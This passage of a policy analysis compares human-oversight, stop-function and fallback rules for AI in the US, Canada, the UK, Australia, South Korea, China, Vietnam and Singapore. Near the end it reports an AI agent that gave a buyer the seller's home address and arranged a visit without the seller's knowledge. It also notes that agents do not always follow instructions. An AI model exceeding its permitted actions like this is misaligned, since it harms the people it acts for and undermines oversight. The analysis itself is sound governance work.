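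The opt-out requirement in M-24-10 would not have applied to the housing-benefit agency, however, because the memo exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, along with cybersecurity and criminal investigations. The exemption makes some sense, since fraudsters have the most reason to opt out. But it also prevented opt-outs by honest claimants whom the model had wrongly flagged, who most need a human to review their case.

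### The two memos compared

The second Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to rewrite M-24-10. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it on 3 April 2025. It merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or critical infrastructure.

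| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Agencies identify the decisions that AI may not take without additional human oversight | Agencies ensure oversight and intervention "suitable" for high-impact uses |
| Fail-safe | Compulsory where immediate human intervention is not practicable | Compulsory when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Opting out to a human | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions such as fraud detection | No general duty |
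| Notice of an adverse decision | Agencies notify the person affected, for rights-impacting AI | No equivalent duty |
| Appeals | Timely human consideration and possible remedy, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Waivers | Agency's chief AI officer, in writing, for a specific system | The same |
| Non-compliant use | Stop by 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | Safely discontinue; agencies had 365 days to document compliance |

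The fail-safe clauses in M-24-10 and M-25-21 are worded similarly but require different things. M-24-10 required agencies to have a fail-safe, a mechanism that limits the harm when something goes wrong, if it was not practicable for a person to intervene in time. M-25-21 lets an agency omit the fail-safe if it finds one impracticable or inconsistent with its existing practice. The new clause is broader because it also covers high-impact uses in which a person could intervene, but it is weaker for fast automated systems, where a fail-safe matters most.

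A footnote in M-25-21 still follows the older logic. Its example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person's approval. The agency must still determine the appropriate oversight for it. The example does not show when an agency would be justified in having no fail-safe.

The duty on human intervention also became less specific. M-24-10 required an agency to review its AI uses and identify decisions that the AI could not take without further human involvement. An inspector could ask to see the results. M-25-21 requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", and an agency and its critics could disagree about what is suitable. Unlike Article 14 of the EU Act, neither memo requires a stop button or a safe state.

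The training requirements changed in a similar way. Both memos require periodic training for AI operators on the specific system they use. M-24-10 also required training and oversight to combat problems in how people and machines work together, and named automation bias as an example. M-25-21 refers more generally to managing "associated risks".

It is unclear how significant these cuts are. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in the first memo and 9,700 in the second, and they suggest that some of the missing detail was there only to teach agencies an unfamiliar subject. They find the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has some stake in its legacy, but the text of the memos supports their finding on the duty to stop non-compliant use.

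The continuity is weaker in the parts that the public would see. Friedler and Selbst themselves see the loss of notice and opt-out as a move away from individual rights and towards general risk management. Editing cannot explain those two cuts, because no remaining clause serves the same purpose. The right to appeal survived, but a claimant who never learns that AI was involved may not know she has anything to appeal. An agency that no longer has to offer a human alternative can also let go of the staff who provided it.

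### Stopping, piloting and waiving

Under M-25-21, an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. It must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly until the agency fixes the problem, and must stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risk. These duties fall on the agency and do not give individual caseworkers a control to halt the system. The plan also need not cover how work will continue without the system.

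OMB replaced M-24-10 four months after the memo's main deadline had passed. The new memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, which in effect started a new compliance period.

M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out "when possible", which keeps part of the old opt-out for pilots. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so a trial in one large city could affect many people. M-24-10 had a narrower exception, for evaluating products before buying them and for testing under controlled conditions.

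The test for waivers hardly changed. A chief AI officer may waive a requirement, including those on oversight and fail-safes, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The finding must be based on an assessment of the specific system. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency normally publishes a summary. OMB had added the annual certification and the public summary to M-24-10 after commenters complained that the officers had too much discretion, and it kept both in 2025.

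These officers also have the job of promoting AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new policy describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". M-24-10 had already given them the conflicting jobs of advocating AI and managing its risks, but the emphasis has since moved towards adoption. Some agencies have gone further in their own rules. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its internal directive, including bans on particular uses. An internal directive ranks below an OMB memo, so M-25-21's conditions for waivers should still apply to high-impact systems.

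M-25-21 appears to remain in force unchanged, and federal agencies were still treating it as the governing policy in late August 2026. A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for buying language models and a way for staff to report outputs that break its principles. That later memo expires two years after it was issued unless OMB decides otherwise. The statutes behind M-25-21 require OMB to update its guidance periodically, so the text of M-25-21 will probably change.

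### When a reviewer takes a system out of the rules

All these duties depend on whether a system counts as high-impact. M-25-21 lists uses that are presumed high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the agency's actions. The list includes deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants. The housing-benefit model would therefore be presumed high-impact.

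An agency can rebut the presumption. M-24-10 allowed only the chief AI officer to do so, based on a documented risk assessment, and barred the officer from delegating the decision. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing, but the officer can overrule it at any time.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, examines the logic and then adopts the AI's work. OPM wanted to encourage agencies that it considered "overly cautious".

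Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OPM tried to reconcile its advice with this by arguing that oversight alone does not exempt a system, but that the official's independent review supplies a separate justification for the decision. The distinction is fair if the review is real. But testing, training and monitoring are not compulsory for a system outside the category, and these could reveal whether officials examine its recommendations or merely accept them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically have a large bearing on who gets the job.

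Under OPM's interpretation, adding a human reviewer can exempt a US agency from all the rules for high-impact AI. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, keep a CV-sorting tool in the high-risk category even if a reviewer is added.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board, which Friedler and Selbst describe as the Canadian counterpart of OMB, first issued the directive in 2019 and has revised it several times. The latest revision described here is from June 2025. The directive ties safeguards to a score rather than a single category.

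A department fills out a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to Friedler and Selbst, the questions cover the stakes of the decision, the field it belongs to, what the system can do, and the risks, including how easily someone could reverse the result. Departments can explain their answers in text boxes, but the explanations do not affect the score. Further questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, and good answers can lower the score. The department then publishes the assessment for other departments and the public to read.

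The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Contingency plan or backup | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | Not compulsory | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | Not compulsory | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | A person | Compulsory | Head of the department |
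| IV | 76–100% | A person | Compulsory | Treasury Board |

From Level III up, a person must make the final decision, which is a stronger requirement than a power to reverse it afterwards. From the same level, the department must also have arrangements to keep the service running if the system is unavailable. Neither the EU AI Act nor either US memo has an equivalent general duty.

Suppose a Canadian federal department ran the housing-benefit model. The model would score points because it affects social assistance and can cost people money they need for rent. The department's answer on reversibility would depend on how far ahead it looked, because a wrongly suspended payment is easy to restore but a resulting eviction is hard to undo. A raw score of 56% would put the model on Level III. A caseworker would then have to make the final decision to suspend a payment, and the department would need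 a plan for days when the model is off and approval of the system from its head.

Now the department completes the questions on mitigation. Under the Treasury Board's scoring rules, a department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points can take 15% off its raw score:

56% × 0.85 = 47.6%

The model drops to Level II, although it has not changed and its false alarms harm claimants as much as before. It may now suspend payments without a caseworker, the contingency plan is no longer required, and an assistant deputy minister can approve it.

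Only systems near the bottom of Level III can avoid its requirements through the discount. A raw score of 58% falls to 49.3%, which is below Level III, while a raw score of 60% falls to 51% and stays within it. A Level IV system can drop only to Level III, where a person still has to make the final decision. Good mitigation may make a system safer, so a discount has some basis, but consultation and careful documentation can earn points without helping a family whose payment stops while the model is down.

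Friedler and Selbst observe that a single score encourages departments to trade one kind of risk or mitigation against another. OMB's minimum practices apply together, and an agency needs a waiver to drop one. Friedler and Selbst also write that the only solid barrier to deployment in Canada is who must sign off. That seems to understate the directive, because a more senior signature does not satisfy the rule on final decisions for a Level III system. The US memos set no comparable point at which a human must decide.

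### What British and Australian departments must do

The Government Digital Service published the UK government's AI Playbook, a guide for civil servants, in February 2025. Its fourth principle calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". It advises teams to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and to plan how staff will intervene if something goes wrong. These recommendations are much like the US clauses on intervention, but the Playbook sets no automatic penalty for departments that ignore them, and no deadline after which a team must switch off a system that falls short.

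Central government's compulsory duties come mainly from a separate instrument, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools within its scope, subject to exemptions. The standard form has fields for how people review the tool's output, what training they receive, and how a member of the public can appeal. A department could complete the form accurately even if its arrangements for these are weak. Journalists and members of parliament can question the published records, and other law, such as data protection law, may require more of departments.

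Australia also emphasises responsibility, but in a policy that departments must follow. The Digital Transformation Agency's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024. It required agencies to name officials accountable for carrying it out and to publish a statement about their use of AI. A second version, from December 2025, added an internal register of AI uses and, for each use within its scope, a named owner and an impact assessment. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence agencies, as the US memos exempt some of their counterparts.

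When a model starts suspending thousands of payments, a named owner helps because staff know whom to call. The owner also needs the authority to halt the model and a way to pay people afterwards. Canada's directive requires such a fallback for systems at Level III and above, while an Australian agency has to identify the need itself when it assesses the system.

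## What do China, South Korea and Vietnam require by law?

South Korea and Vietnam each have a general AI law that requires companies to keep people in charge of riskier systems. China has several narrower rules, aimed mostly at online services. The binding AI rules in all three countries give people some power to intervene, but none requires an organisation to have another way of doing the work after it stops an AI system.

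The penalties are light or incomplete. South Korea can fine a company for poor supervision only if the company ignores an order to improve, and Vietnam does not seem to have set a fine for poor supervision yet. China's most direct advice on emergency stops is in a non-binding document.

### South Korea's duty to supervise

South Korea's AI Basic Act was enacted on 21 January 2025 and has applied since 22 January 2026. It also covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three separate regulatory tracks, of which the one for high-impact AI requires human oversight.

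Article 34 of South Korea's AI Framework Act requires a company that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it, to ensure "human management and supervision" of that AI, in the wording of the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The company must also have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, and records of what it has done.

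The phrase names none of the powers listed in Article 14 of the EU Act. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a duty to have a mechanism for human intervention, while the Korean law firm Shin & Kim mentions only supervision and oversight. If the law requires only supervision, a firm that sells an automatic loan-scoring service could appoint a manager to read a weekly report on the model's decisions and argue that this person supervises it, even if nobody can reverse a refusal or halt the scoring.

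Cooley's reading would rule that out. The rest of Article 34 gives this reading some support, because a company can hardly manage risks or protect users if it cannot step in. But the argument would be much stronger if the Act explicitly mentioned the power to step in.

A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed fields. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) lists fields that include energy, drinking water, medical devices, and assessments for jobs and loans. Another field is decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service. The housing-benefit model would fit that field.

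The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An organisation that only uses a product it has bought counts as a "user". The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, has interpreted "user" to include hospitals with diagnostic tools and employers with hiring software. Under that interpretation, South Korea has no equivalent of Article 26 of the EU Act. The vendor of the supermarket's recruitment tool would have to provide for supervision, but the supermarket would not have to assign a trained recruiter to do it.

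An enforcement decree that took effect with the Act requires companies to publish the main points of their plans on their websites, with the name and contact details of whoever manages and supervises the high-impact AI. They must keep the supporting documents for five years. Like the named owner in an Australian agency, the person named does not necessarily have the authority to stop the system.

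The decree also sets the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used in training. Cooley reports that companies whose systems exceed it may need a risk management plan and user protection measures for the system's whole life cycle. These duties resemble those for high-impact AI but do not include the clause on human supervision.

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Information Society Agency published guidelines on the day the Act took effect, including practical ones for businesses with high-impact AI. Guidelines can help a company work out what good supervision involves, but a company that ignores them faces a penalty only if it also breaches the Act.

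### When a person makes the final decision

Around the time the Act took effect, ministry officials said that a system may fall outside the high-impact category if a person makes the final decision. The ministry has treated this as one of the tests, although the Act's definition of high-impact AI does not depend on it. Officials said that almost the only existing products in the category were self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no driver within set conditions. A company that is unsure of a system's status can ask the ministry to confirm it. The decree gives the ministry 30 days to reply, and the ministry can extend that period once.

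This makes some sense, because a bank has less need for a separate supervisor to watch the scoring model if a loan officer decides every application. But a vendor whose model falls outside Article 34 is also exempt from the duties to manage risk and keep records. The US Office of Personnel Management's advice on hiring software has the same drawback.

The ministry's interpretation also fits poorly with the Act's list of high-impact uses. Lawmakers included employment and loan assessments, where an employee usually signs off on the result. If that sign-off exempted a system, very few systems in those fields would be high-impact. The ministry could also change its interpretation without any amendment to the Act, so a vendor that relies on it takes a risk.

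### From a breach to 30 million won

If the vendor of the automatic loan service has nobody supervising it, the ministry cannot fine the vendor for that alone. Under Article 40, the ministry may investigate and, if it finds a breach, order the vendor to stop or correct it. If the vendor disobeys the order, Article 43 allows an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000).

The same maximum penalty applies, without any prior order, to a company that fails to tell users that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI. It also applies to a foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in South Korea when the Act requires one. The ministry can therefore penalize a company more quickly for failing to notify users than for failing to provide human supervision.

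The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. During that time it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights.

When the government published the draft decree, Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported a debate between critics who thought it left AI "effectively unregulated" and those who thought it would harm competitiveness. On human supervision, the first group has the better case for now. The EU's maximum fines for oversight failures will be far higher than South Korea's once the EU rules apply. However, an order under Article 40 might hurt a Korean company far more than the fine if the company can correct the breach only by taking the service offline.

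Article 34 does not cover what happens to the service after that. A careful company would probably include a manual process in its user protection plan, but the Act only requires that the plan exist.

### China's binding rules

China has no single AI law. It relies on laws, regulations, targeted measures and non-binding technical standards (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises the internet. Four texts matter most for human control.

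| Text | Date | What it provides | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | In force since March 2022 | Manual intervention by platforms; a way for users to avoid personalised recommendations | Warning and correction order, then a fine and suspended updates for some breaches |
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Providers must stop unlawful output | Penalties under other laws, or an order to suspend the service |
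| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | State support for AI and stronger safety supervision | None for companies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published in September 2025 | Advice on human control and emergency stopping | None |

China's 2022 provisions cover online services that use algorithms to choose what people see, such as news feeds, shopping apps and short-video platforms. Article 11 requires platforms to set up mechanisms for manual intervention. In context, this means editorial control, because the same article concerns front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows, where platforms should promote content in line with "mainstream" values. Staff can therefore overrule the algorithm's choice of a top story, but the article does not help users whom the algorithm has treated unfairly.

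Article 17 gives the user more control by requiring a platform to offer either an option that does not depend on the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If the user turns them off, the platform must stop them immediately. The first choice provides a small fallback, because the user still gets an impersonal feed. A platform that makes the second choice does not have to replace the recommendations.

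The two articles also carry different penalties. For a breach of Article 17, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction. If the platform refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless another law sets its own penalty. Article 11 has no fine of its own and depends on penalties elsewhere in Chinese law.

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must also act against them, such as by limiting functions or closing the account.

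This is a duty to stop particular outputs. A chatbot company that found its model producing prohibited material could block those answers and keep everything else running. In the terms used for the benefits agency, this is closer to an override than to a stop function, although the company may have to halt the whole model if it cannot isolate the fault.

Article 13 of the same measures requires providers to offer a safe, stable and continuous service. Few general AI rules mention continuity. The requirement gives providers some reason to keep an older version of a model ready in case they have to switch off the current one. But the article does not mention backups or manual alternatives, and it protects people who use the chatbot. It would not oblige a bank that built its customer service on the model to keep enough staff to answer the phones.

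Neither set of rules would ordinarily cover the housing-benefit agency's fraud model, because it is not an online recommendation service and the agency does not offer it to the public. Chinese data-protection law gives individuals separate rights against automated decisions.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article that commits the state to supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and training data, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require companies to build an override or a stop button. The amendments also raised the law's fines, which can now reach 10 million yuan when a company's failure to remove prohibited content has especially serious consequences. The generative AI measures refer to this law for penalties, so the higher fines give companies a stronger incentive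 to meet their duty to stop unlawful output.

An older part of China's Cybersecurity Law comes closer to requiring a fallback than its new AI article does. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power or banking networks, must keep disaster-recovery backups of important systems and databases, and must have emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents and rehearse them regularly. These duties may cover AI that runs part of such a network. But they were written for attacks and technical failures, so, like the backups in Article 15 of the EU Act, they may not help when the model itself is wrong.

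China also regulates AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. The safeguards Chee lists include compulsory breaks and reminders that the companion is not a real person. The CAC's December 2025 draft of these rules would also have required staff to take over a conversation in which a user threatened suicide. This is more demanding than a general instruction to supervise the system, because someone must be on duty at all hours.

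### What Framework 2.0 adds

The CAC announced the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces the announcement. The framework came from China's computer emergency response centre and TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

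China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 treats the loss of human control as a separate risk. It recommends that people keep the final say at critical points in an AI system's operation and be able to stop the system in an emergency. These recommendations cover much more than unlawful content and resemble the override and stop function in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The revision also grades risks so that more dangerous uses can be subject to stronger measures, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

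The framework is advisory, and a company that ignores it commits no offence. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that it may provide a foundation for future policy, and describes it as the work of a broad coalition of government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

A technical document can also have force in practice. Chinese standards with the prefix "GB/T" are formally voluntary, but services that can shape public opinion must register before launch, and officials review those services using TC260's security requirements for generative AI. If TC260 turned the advice on emergency stopping into such a standard, a company might find it hard to launch a service without a stop function, even though no law required one.

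The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only work on legislation for the healthy development of AI. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. Scholars have published model laws, but the government does not appear to have released a draft of its own.

### Vietnam's broad promise and its narrower duties

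Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 4 sets out a principle broad enough, taken literally, to cover spam filters. In the translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it calls for human oversight and a capacity to intervene "over all decisions and actions" of AI systems.

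The specific duties cover much less. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight and intervention. Deployers must ensure that people can intervene while the system is in use. Unlike South Korea, Vietnam includes intervention in the law itself and places a duty on the organisation that uses the system. Users, the people who work with the system directly, must follow its procedures and may not make unauthorised changes to its features. An employer therefore has to tell its staff in advance which interventions they can make.

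Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, repeats the split between provider and deployer. Article 15 requires both to maintain mechanisms for human monitoring and intervention, and the provider's must suit the system's level of risk (Dương, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*). Neither the law nor Article 15 distinguishes between reversing one output and halting the whole system, and neither mentions a safe state.

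Article 7 of Vietnam's law prohibits anyone from "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the mechanisms for human oversight, intervention and control. Neither Article 14 of the EU Act nor Article 34 of the Korean one has an equivalent prohibition. A company would plainly breach Article 7 if it disconnected a stop button to keep production running, and probably also if it recorded reviews its staff had never carried out. It is less clear whether a manager obstructs oversight by giving each reviewer 800 files a day.

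For public bodies, Article 27 adds that AI may not replace the authority and responsibility of the person legally appointed to decide, who remains responsible for reviewing the system's results. A model that suspended housing benefit by itself would be hard to reconcile with this rule, which resembles Canada's requirement for a human decision at its top two levels. An agency that operates a high-risk system, or one with a significant effect on human rights, must also prepare an impact report that covers people's ability to oversee and intervene, and publish it without state secrets, business secrets or personal data.

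Vietnamese law only encourages companies to apply the national AI ethics framework, but those who use AI in public services have a responsibility to comply with it. Viet Nam News' *AI use must ensure safety, not cause harm to human life* describes the framework more strictly, as requiring organisations to build in safety from the start and ensure human intervention in all AI decisions.

### Forty-six systems, many defined by the missing human

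The prime minister's list of high-risk systems, Decision 33, took effect on 15 August 2026. It names 46 systems in six sectors (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026). Transport accounts for 31 of the systems. The sectors do not include social benefits, so the housing-benefit model would probably not count as high-risk, but the rules for public bodies would still apply to it.

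Several entries depend on the absence of human approval:

- surgical robots that carry out treatment without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings
- banking systems that execute high-value transactions without a person checking them first
- credit systems that grant loans without a credit officer's independent approval
- systems that make final decisions on applications in ethnic and religious affairs without review by the competent authority

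In these cases human approval does take a system out of the category, and the rule is in the published list, whereas in South Korea it comes from an official's interpretation. The published exemption gives companies more certainty, but also a reason to add an approval step that means very little. If a surgeon has to confirm 200 small changes during one operation, the robot may be off the list, but the surgeon is unlikely to be considering each change by the hundredth confirmation. The word "independent" in the entry on credit may help, since an officer who accepts every score is arguably not giving independent approval.

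Providers and deployers of systems already running on 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 in the other listed sectors. Systems that start within six months after 15 August, including those in healthcare, education and finance, have until 1 March 2027. Listed systems that start later get no extra time. During the transition, the authorities can still suspend an existing system if they find that it poses a serious risk.

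### What happens after an incident

Suppose a Vietnamese bank uses AI to approve and send large transfers without a human check, and the system starts sending payments twice.

Under Article 12 of the law, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The bank must record the incident, report it promptly and help fix it. Decree 142 also requires a deployer that detects a risk of serious damage to reduce that risk as far as possible, which here presumably means halting the transfers. The EU Act puts the duty to suspend use more directly on the deployer. Vietnamese officials can also require a suspension or recall when necessary.

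Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The first report is due within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise. A follow-up report is due within 15 days. Companies are supposed to report through a national online portal, but the government had not launched it by early June 2026 and had announced no formal alternative.

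The bank must also compensate its customers, even if it ran the system as the rules require. Article 29 makes the deployer of a high-risk system pay first and then seek repayment from the provider or developer. The exceptions are force majeure, a state of emergency, and damage caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault. This liability may do more to encourage a working stop function than the duty to have one, because every duplicated payment increases the compensation the bank owes.

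Fines are less settled, because Article 29 provides for administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution but leaves the details of the sanctions to the government. When the law was still a draft, Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* noted that the authorities would need a separate decree before they could enforce fines.

The government has since issued Decree 401 on the digital technology industry, which sets fines of up to 200 million dong (about US$7,600) for organisations. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu'à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) describes offences including data-sharing failures, fraud in applications for state support, and using digital products for prohibited acts, but it does not list a failure of human oversight as an offence. It gives the decree's starting date as 22 November 2026, while Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree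 401* (2026) gives 22 December.

The AI law does not require the bank to have staff who can process transfers by hand while the system is off, though banking rules may. Under the reporting rules, serious incidents include disruption to public and essential services, so the harm caused by an interruption can itself count. If a benefits agency halted a faulty model and then could not pay anyone, it might have to report the missed payments within days, but the law would not have required it to prepare another way to pay.

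## What do countries that rely on guidance recommend?

Singapore, Japan, India, the UK and Australia have no general law that requires companies to build human overrides or prepare fallback plans for AI. They publish advice instead, as the US does for private companies through a voluntary framework. In places this advice is more practical than the binding laws of the EU, South Korea or Vietnam, because it explains how to supervise software that acts on its own and tells organisations to make sure they can keep operating without it. A company that ignores the advice usually faces no penalty unless a regulator, a customer or another law imposes one.

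### A matrix for choosing human involvement

Singapore's general advice is in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator. The second edition dates from January 2020.

PDPC distinguishes three degrees of involvement: human in the loop, human over the loop (its usual name for on the loop) and human out of the loop. Under its definition, a human over the loop can take control while the system runs. Out of the loop means the AI acts alone and nobody can override it.

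A company chooses between them by estimating how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The two estimates place the system in one of four cells, from low on both to high on both. PDPC lets each company define harm, because the harm from a hospital's wrong diagnosis is very different from the harm from a clothing store's wrong recommendation.

PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer. Its probability depends on how good the model is, but its severity is low because the customer decides whether to buy. The shop can therefore leave people out of the loop, as long as it reviews that choice regularly. If it began to deliver and charge for recommended food without asking, the reason for the low severity rating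 would no longer apply, and the shop would have to work through the matrix again.

The matrix is less definite when harm is severe but fairly unlikely. Suppose 15 of the housing-benefit model's 150 daily flags are wrong. The harm to those 15 households is serious, but any one flag has only a 10% chance of being wrong. PDPC does not assign a degree of involvement to each cell, so the agency could argue for a caseworker in the loop or a supervisor over it. DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and put a human over the loop, according to Computer Weekly.

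PDPC mentions other factors that could settle such a case, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain redress, and whether a person could realistically take part in the decision. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody could approve each trade.

For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control, with enough information to make a meaningful decision, or to shut the system down safely if human control is not possible. PDPC also advises every company to have a response plan in case its measures against a risk fail, but lets the company decide what the plan contains.

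### Approvals, limits and stops for AI agents

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. On 22 January 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced guidance for companies that use agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, revised the guidance after receiving comments from more than 60 companies. The current text, version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

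IMDA advises companies to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. It suggests four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain sum

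In October, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an incident that shows why messages are on the list. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that an agent handling an online sale gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. If the agent had needed approval to send messages, the seller could have stopped it.

Every checkpoint also takes human attention, and IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee all of an agent's work at scale. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but needs approval each session to edit them. A developer can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but the agent must ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. GovTech, the government's technology agency, found that approvals were tiring its own developers,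 so it let them run agents in closed-off environments where some commands need no approval.

The January version recommended regular audits of human oversight. Version 1.5 adds two things to measure, which are how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. IMDA notes that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the agent is rarely wrong. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 of them, the chance that all 100 are correct is

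0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of the time, a perfect reviewer would override nothing, just like one who approved everything unread. A company would learn more by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Spain's AI supervision agency suggests for high-risk systems.

IMDA recommends limiting agents through access controls, because agents do not always follow instructions. For example, a company that does not want an agent to use a payment tool should block the agent's access to it, not just instruct the agent not to use it. An agent should have "least privilege", which means access only to the data and tools that its task requires. The person who authorises the agent should not be able to give it more access than they have.

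Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has built limits of this kind into its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so they apply even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

Both versions recommend having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Version 1.5 ties the response to the seriousness of the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a more serious one might halt the agent until a person has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction, companies should consider "termination and fallback solutions", which IMDA does not explain further.

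Version 1.5 also recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because nobody can reach the supervisor. This is usually safer for an agent that deletes files or buys goods. But it could cause harm at the benefits agency, where nobody would get paid if an agent needed approval to release each payment and the approval software crashed.

IMDA's advice on staff skills comes closer to a fallback plan. IMDA warns that as agents take over entry-level work, employees may forget how to carry out critical processes by hand and be unable to step in when the agents malfunction or become unavailable. It therefore advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practice to keep them. The general AI laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam do not expressly require this.

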